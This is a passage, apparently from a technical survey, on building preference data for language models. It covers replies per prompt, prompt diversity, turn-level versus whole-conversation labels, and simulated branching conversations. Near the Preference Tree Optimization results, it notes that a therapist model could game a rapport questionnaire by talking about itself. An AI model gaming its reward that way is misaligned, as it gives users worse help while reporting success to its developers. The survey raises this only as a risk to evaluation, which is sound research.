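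Song and colleagues conclude that extra replies help more than extra prompts because comparisons among more replies give a clearer signal. But supervised training, which uses no comparisons, only the reply that the reward model ranked first, also gained 1.25 to 2.43 points from the longer rankings, about as much as PRO. The best of four replies is usually better than the best of two, so a good part of the benefit probably comes from having a better reply to imitate.

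The source of the added replies may matter even more. In all four rows of the table, 3,000 prompts with four replies scored higher than 24,000 prompts with two. For LLaMA-7B with PRO, the scores were 55.35 and 55.16. The smaller dataset has a quarter of the replies and needs fewer judgements, so the result holds whether size is measured in replies or judgements. But two more replies of the same kind seem unlikely to make up for losing seven-eighths of the prompts. The third and fourth replies came from different models than the first two, and if the reward model often ranked them first, the longer rankings taught a different style of answer. A cleaner test would draw all four replies from one source.

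The experiment has two other limits as evidence about annotation. No person ranked the four replies, so the results don't reflect the fatigue or disagreement that longer rankings might cause. Both reward models also came from OpenAssistant. If they share a bias, training on the top reply out of four selects for it more strongly than training on the top out of two, and the scores will rise even if the replies are no better. GPT-4's verdicts make this less worrying but don't rule it out.

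People can do the ranking at this scale. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also started mainly from existing pairs, including some from HH-RLHF, and added a third reply from a stronger model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. People then ranked the three replies to each of 150,000 prompts. Because K = 3 for every prompt, the dataset does not show how well pairs would have worked for the same money.

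### Diversity is not the number of prompts

Meta said it wanted diverse prompts, but the number of prompts is a poor measure of diversity because many can be similar, as they are in HH-RLHF. Song and colleagues instead propose $d = u\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of prompts and $u$ is the share of two-token sequences in them that are distinct. If $u$ stays the same, doubling the prompts raises $d$ by only 41%. In their experiments, reward scores rose roughly linearly with $d$, and this fit was better than one using the number of prompts. They chose the square root empirically for this dataset, so other collections of prompts may need a different exponent.

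Choosing diverse prompts can substitute for collecting more of them, though the measured gains are small. Song and colleagues doubled a set of 6,000 prompts by adding ones that overlapped little with the originals. Compared with adding prompts at random, this raised scores with PRO by 0.07, 0.64 and 0.20 points for two, three and four replies per prompt. With supervised training and two replies, it lowered the score by 0.44 points.

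In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) generated 100 million prompts with a language model, grouped them into a million clusters, and drew each round's 50,000 prompts from different clusters. This gave their model an average score of 7.89, compared with 7.79 when prompts were drawn at random.

They also tested the trade-off between replies and prompts under a computing budget instead of an annotation budget. Each round generated 10 million replies. A judge model picked the best reply to each prompt, and the team trained on the selected replies.

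| Replies per prompt | Prompts per round | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 7.80 |
| 200 | 50,000 | 7.89 |
| 400 | 25,000 | 7.88 |

At this scale, how the budget is divided between prompts and replies hardly matters, and choosing the prompts well helped as much as the best division did. People could not realistically read 200 replies per prompt, so the result is of little use in deciding whether they should rank two or four.

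### More pairs from the same prompts

Other experiments favour new prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, describes two tests with DPO. In the first, performance rose as the number of unique prompts grew. In the second, the team kept about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with four replies, and made more pairs from those replies. The dataset grew from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then to 383,000, nearly all six possible pairs per prompt. Average performance stayed about the same, and scores fell slightly on three benchmarks, including one in mathematics and one in reading.

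This is strong evidence against premise 2 for DPO. The five extra pairs per prompt came with no new text, and some had a mediocre reply as the preferred one. The result is not evidence against collecting four replies, because a developer who pairs the best of four with one other reply still benefits from the wider choice, even if the remaining pairs are useless.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, comes closer to testing new replies. The team repeated prompts in its DPO data with additional replies, generated by varying the temperature (the randomness of sampling). It saw no clear benefit and concluded that diverse, unique prompts were more worthwhile. But replies from one model at several temperatures may differ little, whereas Song and colleagues' extra replies came from other models. The two results are compatible if an added reply helps mainly when it is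 better than the existing ones or of a different kind.

Research on search engines has a similar budget question. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) held the number of relevance labels fixed and compared one labelled passage for every query with two for half of the queries, three for a third and four for a quarter. The quality of the top search results fell as the number of labels per query rose. However, this setting lacks the numerical advantage of rankings, because a fourth label adds only one label, while a fourth reply in a ranking adds three comparisons.

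The contrast within a pair can matter much more than the number of pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues trained models on several kinds of pair and had people compare the models' answers. A model trained on 277 ordinary pairs, in which an annotator had chosen between two sampled replies, had an Elo rating of 1465. The rating was 1612 with 277 pairs that each matched an original reply with a version rewritten to fix every passage the annotator disliked. Splitting each rewrite into single steps produced 1,303 pairs but raised the rating only to 1634, a further gain that was not statistically significant, and the team warns against simply counting pairs.

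### Choosing comparisons during collection

A team can choose the next comparisons based on the results so far, instead of fixing K or the set of pairs in advance.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tested this approach in a simulation in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025). They gave 100 items hidden true values, simulated judges who made errors and sometimes declared ties, and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the true values. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from the Swiss tournaments used in chess. In each round, it pairs items when the estimated probability $p$ that one beats the other is near 50%. It measures how informative a comparison is by $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50%. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better. The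 researchers calculate that Swiss InfoGain needs about 86% fewer comparisons.

That figure will not carry over to ordinary preference data. With 2,500 comparisons among 100 items, each item appears in about 50, whereas most replies in a preference dataset appear in a single ranking. The simulation also has no text, so nothing learned about one item can help with another, and it cannot show whether a new prompt would help more than another comparison. Its result applies best to a team with many replies to one prompt and too little time to compare them all.

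The simulation also assumes that every comparison costs the same. Swiss InfoGain tends to select near-ties, the pairs on which people most often contradict their own earlier choices. These pairs can still be informative for a developer who wants accurate scores, but they may be a poor choice for DPO, which works better with a clear gap between the two replies.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) tests adaptive choice with reward models for language, comparing eight ways of selecting comparisons within and across prompts. Its proposed methods did better when annotators worked in small batches and the reward model was updated more often. But small batches are awkward in practice. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously while their model trained, and found that the software became complicated, errors were hard to trace, and bad labels could reach the reward model before anyone noticed.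 They recommended larger batches with time for quality checks. Meta later collected its comparisons in weekly batches, partly because each new version of the model needed fresh replies. A team on that schedule could still revise its choice of prompts and pairs once a week.

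## What a ranking of replies says about a whole conversation

In all the experiments on the number of replies, judges assess what the assistant should have said next. A user with a wilting plant wants it to recover, and the reply that looks best now may not lead to that. Turn-level preferences record which reply looks best at one point, while conversation-level preferences record how well the whole conversation helps the user reach their goal.

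Ranking single replies and ranking whole conversations can give different results, most obviously when one reply is a clarifying question. Suppose a user asks about the rules of football, and 60% of people who send that message mean association football while the rest mean the American game. A direct answer about association football satisfies at most 60% of them. Asking "Which kind?" satisfies nobody at first, but if the model then answers correctly 90% of the time, 90% of users get what they wanted. A judge who sees only the next reply may well prefer the direct answer because it is complete, especially if the judge also had association football in mind.

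Let $R$ be the quality of the finished conversation. The value of a reply $y$ in context $x$ is then

$$Q(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid x, y\,],$$

an average over everything the user might say next and everything the model might say in return. The reply that leads to the best conversation is the one with the highest $Q$. This value depends on the model that carries on the conversation. If the model gives the right rules only half the time even after the user has clarified, the direct answer is the better choice, at 60% against 50%. So the correct label for a pair can change as the model improves, which is not true of a judgement about how well a reply reads.

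Judging whole conversations doesn't always favour replies that ask questions, since each question takes the user's time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that scores entire dialogues, found that the model K2-Think V2 succeeded fairly often but had a strongly negative score because it took too many turns. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), one method that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, and a method that never asked was right 79.2%. After a penalty for each question, the method that asked scored 0.486 and the one that never asked scored 0.584.

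### Labelling a question by the answers it leads to

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that language models rarely ask clarifying questions because their replies are judged one turn at a time. They tried labelling each reply by what happens two turns later.

They used short factual questions for which several annotators had supplied answers. Where the annotators read a question differently, it has several correct answers, and the team created one simulated user for each. The labelling then went as follows:

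1. A model proposes six clarifying questions.
2. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question in line with the answer that user expects.
3. A second model reads the exchange and gives a final answer.
4. The score of a clarifying question is the share of users who got the answer they expected.

The scores determine which question in a pair is preferred, and DPO trains on the pairs. For comparison, the team labelled the same candidates with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The test used 1,960 questions, and GPT-4 simulated the user. The table shows F1, which rises when more of the expected answers are covered and falls when wrong ones are included.

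| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised training only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO on the reward model's labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO on outcome labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO on outcome labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Outcome labels beat the reward model's labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which is good evidence that a single-turn reward model is poor at picking useful questions. It is weaker evidence for the original suspicion, because the systems in those two rows always ask a question. They differ in which question they ask, and no person compared a question with a direct answer. The outcome labels also used the known correct answers, which the reward model did not have.

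Some of the benefit of asking clarifying questions probably comes from the simulation. The best method beat answering directly by 11 to 13 points on ambiguous questions, but also by 12 to 15 points on unambiguous ones, where there should be little to clarify. The simulated users knew the target answer when they replied. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still hint strongly at it, which a real user who doesn't know the answer can't do.

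The model in the last row is closest to what a developer would want, one that asks only when asking helps. Its training pairs also included a direct answer, which was preferred in any tie. With Llama 2, the model answered 44% of questions directly and scored 24.3. When the 44% were chosen at random instead, the score was 23.4, so judging by its final answers, the model had learned only a little about when to ask.

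### What a tree adds and what it leaves out

Unlike a flat pair with a one-message context, the basil tree shows how a model should respond to "Soaking wet," because the judge also ranked the replies that came after the user's answer. A reward model trained on the tree therefore learns something about using clarifications and recovering from bad advice.

Preference data with longer contexts seems to help. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model's reply at the end of a conversation beats its own reply to the same request sent alone. Every final request makes sense by itself, so a rate below 50% means the earlier turns made the model's replies worse. After DPO on a single-turn preference dataset, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 35.0%. Adding 10,000 multi-turn conversations raised this to 41.2%, and adding 20,000 from a slightly different mixture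 raised it to 44.2%.

None of those conversations came from a tree. Graf and colleagues generated many of them by having a model write user messages related to an existing prompt and placing them before that prompt as earlier turns. The gain shows the value of longer contexts, which flat pairs can also have. Since the final requests do not depend on the earlier turns, the test cannot measure how well a model steers a conversation.

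But sibling rankings never compare threads in different branches, as the basil tree showed. They also never record how a conversation turned out. Making the tree deeper doesn't add either kind of information.

The missing comparisons can't be worked out from the ones that exist. Suppose the four finished basil conversations had either of these sets of scores:

| Thread ends at | Follows first reply | Scores, case 1 | Scores, case 2 |
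|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Is the soil dry or wet? | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Is the soil dry or wet? | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Water it every day. | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | Water it every day. | 0 | 4 |

In both cases, 6 beats 7 and 9 beats 10. The best conversation starts with the question in the first case and with the advice to water in the second. The judge ranked the question above the advice, but from the opening message alone.

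Comparing how the two branches ended doesn't reliably fill the gap, because the user's messages differ too. The user answered the question with "Soaking wet" and the advice with "I did, and it looks worse." Part of that difference is an effect of the reply, because a good question draws out useful information. The rest is chance. Another user might have answered "Not sure," and in a tree written by volunteers, two people may have imagined different plants.

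One continuation per branch is therefore a noisy test of the reply above it. If a reply improves the expected outcome by half a standard deviation, and outcomes follow a normal curve, the better reply will lead to the better outcome in only 64% of pairs of continuations. Using the same follow-up in both branches would remove some noise, but also much of the effect. "Soaking wet" makes no sense as a response to "Water it every day," and a clarifying question doesn't help if the user's next message doesn't answer it.

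### Comparing whole conversations

A more direct approach is to have judges read two finished conversations and choose one. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that this is also the more natural judgement, because only the full conversation shows whether the assistant reached the goal. They warn that judging intermediate replies can introduce harmful biases, since the quality of a reply may depend heavily on what comes later. Their examples include a chatbot that asks for more details and a seller who opens with a price that seems too high but is part of a sound plan for the negotiation.

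The main test is a simulated lesson. One model plays a teacher and another plays a student who prefers a certain way of learning, such as hands-on activities or lectures. The teacher is not told which. Gemini Ultra then picks the better of two complete lessons on the same topic, based on whether the explanations are clear and the student takes part.

Shani and colleagues trained teachers on three kinds of label:

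- **Predicted effect.** The judge sees the lesson so far and two possible replies, and predicts which will lead to a better lesson.
- **Played-out effect.** The simulation continues from both replies to the end, and the judge compares the two finished lessons. The label then goes to the replies at the fork.
- **Whole conversation.** The judge compares two complete lessons that share only their starting point.

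The first two are turn-level labels, and the teachers trained on them treated each turn as a separate problem. With whole-conversation labels, the training algorithm also estimated how each reply would affect the final result.

The team used RLHF with all three kinds of label. It also developed an algorithm for whole conversations, *multi-turn preference optimization* (MTPO), in which the teacher competes against itself. MTPO values a reply by the chance that the finished lesson will beat another lesson by the same teacher, started from the beginning. The second lesson doesn't have to pass through the same context, so MTPO can compare lessons on different branches, unlike sibling rankings.

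The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's lessons in 1,000 comparisons. "Turn-level RLHF" used the predicted-effect labels, and the MTPO results are for its strongest variant.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation RLHF against turn-level RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against turn-level RLHF | 72.3% | at least 93% |
| MTPO against whole-conversation RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

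The first row best shows the effect of the label, since both methods use RLHF, although the whole-conversation version also plans across turns. The advantage was small for the smaller model and large for the bigger one. The third row compares two methods that both learn from whole conversations, so MTPO's lead there comes from the algorithm.

The played-out labels did surprisingly badly, and were apparently no better than asking the judge to guess how each lesson would end. In a separate set of comparisons with a smaller judge model, RLHF on predicted effects beat RLHF on played-out effects 51.5% of the time. Whole-conversation RLHF beat the predicted version 60.1% of the time and the played-out version 59.2% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates of a reply's value go out of date as the teacher changes during training, and that comparing replies at one fork gives no information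 about other paths. The noise in single continuations may also have contributed.

In a second experiment, a model sold cars to a simulated customer, and its score was an objective outcome, the sale price. MTPO learned only from which of two conversations was better, and reached an average score of 58.6. Standard reinforcement learning on the price itself reached 58.4, and RLHF on the comparisons reached 53.2. So comparisons between whole conversations can be informative enough to replace a numerical score.

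These simulations strongly support whole-conversation labels, but the tests favour them. The lesson judge used the same criteria for the final test as for the whole-conversation labels, and no human judged the lessons. The models were also small, and the lessons depended on a student's hidden preference, which is where early replies should matter most.

### Two futures from one fork

A developer can also use whole-conversation scores to train individual replies. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) do this with REFUEL, a method described in *Regressing the Relative Future*. The model completes a conversation of up to five turns with a simulated user. The software then returns to a randomly chosen turn, has the model write a different reply, and continues the conversation from there to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

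If the same model and the same simulated user carry on both branches, the difference between the two final scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in $Q$ between the two replies. Any one difference is noisy, but the errors average out over many forks. Write $g(y)$ for how far training has raised the log-probability of a reply above its value at the start of the current round, and $R$ and $R'$ for the two final scores. REFUEL minimizes

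$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\big[\,g(y) - g(y')\,\big] - \big[\,R - R'\,\big]\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ controls how far the model may move in one round. As in DPO, the two replies need the same context so that an unknown term cancels. Unlike DPO, REFUEL takes its target from the ends of the branches, and it uses the size of the gap as well as its direction.

REFUEL also changes where the contexts come from. In a fixed dataset, somebody else wrote the assistant's earlier turns. A model trained on those turns may be poorly prepared to continue from its own replies, including its mistakes, as it must when deployed. OpenAssistant's trees have the same problem because people wrote most of the earlier turns.

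Gao and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. All four versions below started from Llama 3 8B and used the same squared loss with newly generated replies. The figures are average win rates against the original model over five turns, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Source of contexts | Train only the last reply | Train any reply on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
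| The model's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Looking ahead and using realistic contexts each added about 2.5 points, whether or not the other was present, so each accounted for roughly half of REFUEL's gain. This split is only approximate because the win rate at each turn comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points.

REFUEL seems to give up some quality at the first turn for better quality later. The version in the top left of the table won 60.0% of comparisons at the first turn but only 48.4% at the fifth, while REFUEL went from 55.2% to 58.6%. By the fifth turn, REFUEL had also overtaken Llama 3.1 70B, which fell from 70.4% to 55.4%, although the larger model was still better on average.

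In another test, the user's questions came from existing dialogues and stayed the same whatever the model said. REFUEL still beat the strongest alternative, by 82.8% to 80.2% on conversations from HH-RLHF and by 79.6% to 73.4% on a second dataset. The gain may come from later replies building on earlier ones, since the model couldn't draw better information out of the user. That kind of planning is less demanding than knowing when to ask a question.

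### Pairs that differ at every turn

REFUEL relies on a reward model to score whole conversations, but most reward models have been trained on few comparisons between whole conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that standard preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and of multi-turn pairs that differ only in the last reply. Their method, also called MUSIC, creates pairs of conversations that differ over several turns, without human labelling.

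It starts with the opening turns of an existing conversation and continues them twice, for up to five more turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant. In the preferred conversation, the assistant answers normally. In the rejected one, the assistant first changes the user's request into a related but different one and answers that instead. The dataset keeps the user's original message, so the assistant's replies look fluent but repeatedly fail to address what the user asked. The simulated user responds to each conversation separately, so the two diverge.

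Li and colleagues added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 from Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. They trained one reward model on the combined data and another on the Skywork pairs alone. They then used each reward model to choose an assistant's reply from two, four or eight candidates at every turn of three-turn conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently preferred the conversations produced with the MUSIC-trained model, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates.

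Accuracy on RewardBench, which is mainly single-turn, also rose:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 85.7% | 91.9% | 83.8% | 88.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork and MUSIC | 87.2% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 89.7% | 82.5% |

The multi-turn pairs did not harm single-turn judgement. The improvement in reasoning is harder to explain, and it suggests that some of the benefit has nothing to do with conversations. Both reward models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 examples. That is about 2.2 passes through the Skywork data but 1.5 through the larger mixture, so the baseline may have overfitted more. A third reward model, trained with 31,000 extra pairs that differed only in the last reply, would have shown how much the multi-turn contrast contributed. Another weakness is that Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote the added pairs and judged which conversations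 were better.

MUSIC also does not address the clarifying-question problem. Its rejected conversations are meant to be worse at *every* turn, so a reward model could rank every pair correctly by scoring each reply separately and adding the scores. To learn that a weaker-looking reply can lead to a better conversation, the model would need pairs in which the better conversation has the less attractive opening.

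### Why turn-level judgements may be easier to learn

In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected people's judgements of both individual turns and whole conversations, and their conclusion seems to favour turn-level data. Their dataset, InterMT, covers conversations that mix text and images, such as a request to draw a vase followed by a request to move it. AI agents built a tree from each of 15,604 opening questions, typically with one to three follow-up questions and two to four replies at each step. Annotators scored and compared individual turns, then whole conversations, producing 32,459 sets of annotations. InterMT therefore includes comparisons across branches and judgements of the outcome, both of which OpenAssistant's rankings lack.

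The team used the pairwise loss to train judge models on two kinds of comparison. *Prefix preference* compares two replies that follow the same conversation history. *Chain preference* compares two whole conversations that share an opening question but have different first replies. Training on turn-level preferences was generally more effective, and models trained directly on whole conversations often failed to capture what people preferred.

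The same annotations also show that a conversation can go wrong even when each reply is good. Chen and colleagues describe conversations in which every reply scored well, but the assistant drifted from what the user had asked for and left out key steps. Judge models trained on single turns could predict preferences between whole conversations, and the reverse, but transfer was easier from whole conversations to single turns. The team attributes this to a person's overall aim being stable, while turn-level preferences depend more on the moment.

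These results are compatible with those of Shani and colleagues, because a label can be closer to what a developer wants and still be harder to learn from. Unlike a turn-level label, which applies to a single reply, a conversation-level label covers all the replies and doesn't identify the one that made the difference. Suppose two conversations differ at five turns, each turn matters equally, and the differences are independent and normally distributed. The better conversation has the better reply at any given turn only 65% of the time. With ten turns, the figure falls to 60%. If the quality of a conversation is roughly the sum of its turns, judging the turns separately gives much more information for the same number of labels.

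That sum is inaccurate when an early reply changes what is possible later. A teacher who finds out how a student likes to learn can improve every turn that follows, and judging the first reply alone won't fully capture that benefit. The simulated lessons were built around a hidden fact of this kind. In the image conversations, each turn more often has its own visible result, such as whether the vase moved, so adding up the turns may be more accurate.

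The experiments also differed in how easily they could get labels. Shani and colleagues could generate comparisons easily, and the judge in their final test agreed with the training labels by design. In MUSIC, the preferred conversation is known in advance. InterMT depended on a limited number of human judgements of long conversations, and it measured how well a judge model predicts people's choices, not how well an assistant behaves after training. MUSIC also added whole-conversation pairs to a larger set of ordinary ones, so its success is not evidence for replacing turn-level data.

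AI judges may not be a safe way to get more whole-conversation labels. Chen and colleagues found that AI and human annotators agreed about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations. They also tested six models released in 2024 and 2025, whose scores correlated only weakly with people's. The correlations were 0.18 to 0.24 for turns and 0.09 to 0.19 for conversations, and were lower for conversations in all 12 settings. When the models chose between two options, they matched people 50% to 55% of the time for both turns and conversations, which is close to guessing. Newer models may do better, and judging text alone may be easier. Still, the weak agreement is a reason to check AI judgements of whole conversations against people's before training on them.

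Someone who already has a conversation tree could have people compare whole threads to check whether higher-ranked replies lead to better conversations. In the basil tree, a judge could compare the thread that ends at message 6 with the one that ends at message 9, which together contain only seven different messages. The comparison would show whether the first reply that the judge ranked higher also led to the better conversation. One such comparison is unreliable because the user's follow-ups differ, but a few thousand across many trees would show how often rankings of replies disagree with judgements of whole conversations, and for which kinds of reply.

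## Scoring a reply by the branches that follow it

People take a long time to compare thousands of whole threads. If a language model plays the user, a developer can generate new branches as needed and use their endings to judge which earlier reply was better.

### From endings back to replies

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same context.
2. A *simulated user*, usually another language model with instructions about whom to play, responds to each reply, and the conversation continues.
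3. A judge or an automatic test scores each finished conversation.
4. Each earlier reply gets the average score of the endings below it.
5. The developer compares siblings by these averages.

Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question, and the model tries a direct answer and a clarifying question, each with three continuations:

| First reply | Scores of the endings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.17 |
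| Clarifying question | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.83 |

The clarifying question wins, even if it looked like the weaker reply at the time. A developer using DPO can store this result as a flat pair and discard the six continuations. OpenAssistant published its trees as the dataset, whereas here the tree is only used to label pairs.

The continuations can supply further pairs, but only where the simulated user sent the same message, because the later replies are otherwise not siblings.

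Averaging over several playouts makes the label more reliable. If one reply is better than its sibling by half a standard deviation, playing out each reply three times instead of once raises the chance of a correct label from 64% to 73%, and playing out each sixteen times raises it to 92%. REFUEL uses the smallest such tree, playing out each of two replies once.

Gao and colleagues point out that returning a language model to an earlier turn is trivial, because the software only has to feed in the partial conversation again. A person cannot forget the reply they have just read, so all the experiments below train with simulated users.

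### Branched and linear interviews

*Conversation Forests* (Savage, 2025) compared branched and linear training on medical interviews. A doctor model asks a simulated patient two questions. GPT-4o then proposes a diagnosis from the transcript, and another instance of GPT-4o scores it 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

In the linear arm, the doctor model held ten separate interviews per case. In the branched arm, it asked four opening questions and followed each with four alternative second questions.

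| Per case | Linear | Branched |
|---|---|---|
| First questions | 10 | 4 |
| Second questions | 10 | 16 |
| Total questions | 20 | 20 |
| Graded endings | 10 | 16 |
| Endings behind each first question's score | 1 | 4 |

Training used the scores directly as numerical rewards, so the experiment stored no preferences. Savage adapted *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each output's reward with the average reward in its group. In the branched arm, a second question's group consists of its siblings. The table below shows the share of available points each model earned on new cases.

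| Model | Before training | Linear | Branched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 45.4% | 49.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 45.5% | 36.2% | 48.8% |

Branching did better than linear training with both models, but the 12.6-point gap for Ministral is mostly because linear training made that model worse. Compared with the untrained models, branching gained 4.1 and 3.3 points. Savage gives a single score for each arm, without error bars, so it is hard to know how much of these gains is luck.

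The arms also received different amounts of feedback. Both generated 20 questions per case, but the branched arm had 16 graded endings and the linear arm had ten, so GPT-4o gave the branched arm 60% more grades. A linear arm with 16 interviews would have shown whether the extra grading explains the result. The branched arm was also at a disadvantage because it tried only four opening questions per case.

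The layout itself probably still matters. In the branched arm, training compares second questions that follow the same opening, so a lucky opening cannot make a poor second question look good. That can happen in the linear arm, because the second questions being compared follow different openings.

The branched Llama model also learned to ask broader questions. Three medical professionals rated questions from 100 test conversations on a scale from 1 (needs several sentences to answer) to 5 (yes or no). The average rating was 2.7 after branched training and 3.1 after linear training (p = 0.04). A broad question is useful because of the answer it draws out, so this change is consistent with early questions getting credit for later results.

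### Looking ahead, then keeping one path

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated branches to produce preference data. Its therapist model practises motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. At each turn, the model writes several replies, the software simulates a fixed number of messages after each one, and GPT-3.5 scores the results. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become a DPO pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1. The conversation then continues only from the highest-scoring reply, as in HH-RLHF's helpfulness task.

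The team compared two settings. With no look-ahead, GPT-3.5 scored the conversation right after the therapist's reply. With a look-ahead of five, it scored the conversation after up to three more messages from the patient and two from the therapist. This comparison is close to a direct test of turn-level labels against labels that depend on later turns.

GPT-3.5 also played the patients, using 96 profiles that varied in age, problem (smoking or obesity), willingness to cooperate and other traits. The therapist began as Llama-2-7B without instruction tuning, and each setting ran for seven rounds of data generation and training. The table shows the best round for each setting.

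| Model | Session satisfaction | Working alliance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.521 | 3.385 | 3.453 |
| No look-ahead (round 4) | 3.969 | 3.585 | 3.777 |
| Look-ahead of five (round 7) | 4.190 | 3.775 | 3.982 |

Both settings clearly improved on the untrained model. They differed significantly from each other only in working alliance, the rapport between therapist and patient (p = 0.03). For the final score, p was 0.08. Choosing the best of seven rounds by their test scores also makes the comparison less trustworthy.

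The full set of rounds is more persuasive, because the look-ahead version had the higher final score in all seven, averaging 3.85 against 3.65. Its best score came in the last round, while the other version peaked in the fourth. This suggests that looking ahead helped, although the rounds are not independent tests, because each starts from the previous one's model. Looking ahead also required generating up to six messages per candidate reply instead of one. The team did not test whether using the same amount of computation on more conversations without look-ahead would have worked as well.

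It is less certain what the scores measure. The working-alliance questionnaire covers whether the therapist shared its feelings and told the patient when it was happy or sad. A model could raise its score by talking about itself, which is not obviously better counselling. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such gaming and report that the judge's scores correlated only moderately with human assessments.

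A shorter look-ahead takes less computation. *PCQC* (2026), a method for medical consultations, has a simulated patient answer each candidate question and scores how useful the answer is for the diagnosis. The consultation continues from only one of these questions. A separate reward for the final diagnosis accounts for benefits that appear later.

### Predicting the outcome instead of simulating it

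A trained *critic*, a model that estimates how much a reply helps, can replace the branches altogether. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, trained one on pairs of whole conversations about the same task. The critic gives every reply a score $A$, and the pairwise loss compares the totals:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A(x_t, y_t) - \beta \sum_t A(x'_t, y'_t)\Big).$$

The sums run over the turns of the better conversation and the worse one, so the critic learns to score single turns from preferences between whole conversations.

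To train the assistant, Zhou and colleagues took stored conversations and sampled 16 new replies at each turn. The critic ranked the replies, and the team ran DPO on pairs made of one random reply from the top half and one from the bottom half. They did not continue the conversation from any of the 16 replies, so each conversation remained a single path. Savage describes SWEET-RL differently, as continuing from a top-ranked reply.

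The main evaluation was a programming task in which the assistant had to find out from a simulated colleague what a function should do and then write it. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B passed all the hidden tests on 22.4% of tasks. Its success rate rose to 34.4% after training with a version of DPO that compares whole conversations, and to 40.4% after training with SWEET-RL instead.

However, the critic had access to the correct solution to each task. Without it, the success rate was 31.2%, lower than that of DPO, a simpler method. SWEET-RL is therefore much better suited to tasks with a known answer than to open-ended chat. It also needs more data. With about 3,000 training examples, it did worse than DPO on whole conversations.

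### Branching the user's side as well

A good question can fail because one simulated user happened to give an unhelpful answer. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by sampling several answers. From a chosen point in a coaching session, the coach model writes three replies and the client model gives three responses to each. The two models then repeat this once from each response, which produces 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 endings.

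Every sibling has the same number of branches below it. If the numbers differed, replies with fewer branches would win or lose by luck more often, because an average over two endings varies more than an average over twenty.

Long and colleagues have a model judge rate each of the coach's replies, not just the ending. The score of a message $n$ is

$$Q(n) = r(n) + \gamma \times \big(\text{average of } Q \text{ over the messages that follow } n\big),$$

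where $r(n)$ is the judge's rating from 1 to 5, or zero for a client message, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later turns. The coach's next reply comes two messages later, so its rating counts $\gamma^2$ times. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. An open question rated 3, followed by coach replies that average 4.5, scores 3 + 0.81 × 4.5 = 6.65. A reply rated 4, followed by replies that average 3, scores only 6.43.

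The judge rates three qualities separately: encouraging talk of change, responding well to resistance, and empathy. A pair enters the DPO data only if the preferred reply is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The method compares replies at the same level of the tree. At the coach's second turn, this can pair replies to different client messages, and DPO's cancellation would not hold for those pairs.

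The client model trains on the same tree with the preferences reversed, so it learns to say things that the coach handles badly. After 12 rounds, the coach averaged 4.25 out of 5 against a difficult client. A coach trained with a fixed client averaged 3.10, and one with no preference training averaged 2.57. The fixed-client version also used a tree, so the experiment shows the value of a client that keeps getting harder but doesn't test the value of the tree.

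### What branching costs

With four replies per turn, the number of endings quadruples every turn, from 16 after two turns to 1,024 after five and more than a million after ten. Savage calls this growth the method's main limitation and stopped at two turns. Narrower trees only delay the problem. *ATPO* (2026), on medical dialogues of up to eight turns, includes a baseline that gives every reply two children and prunes no branches, which allows up to 256 endings per case.

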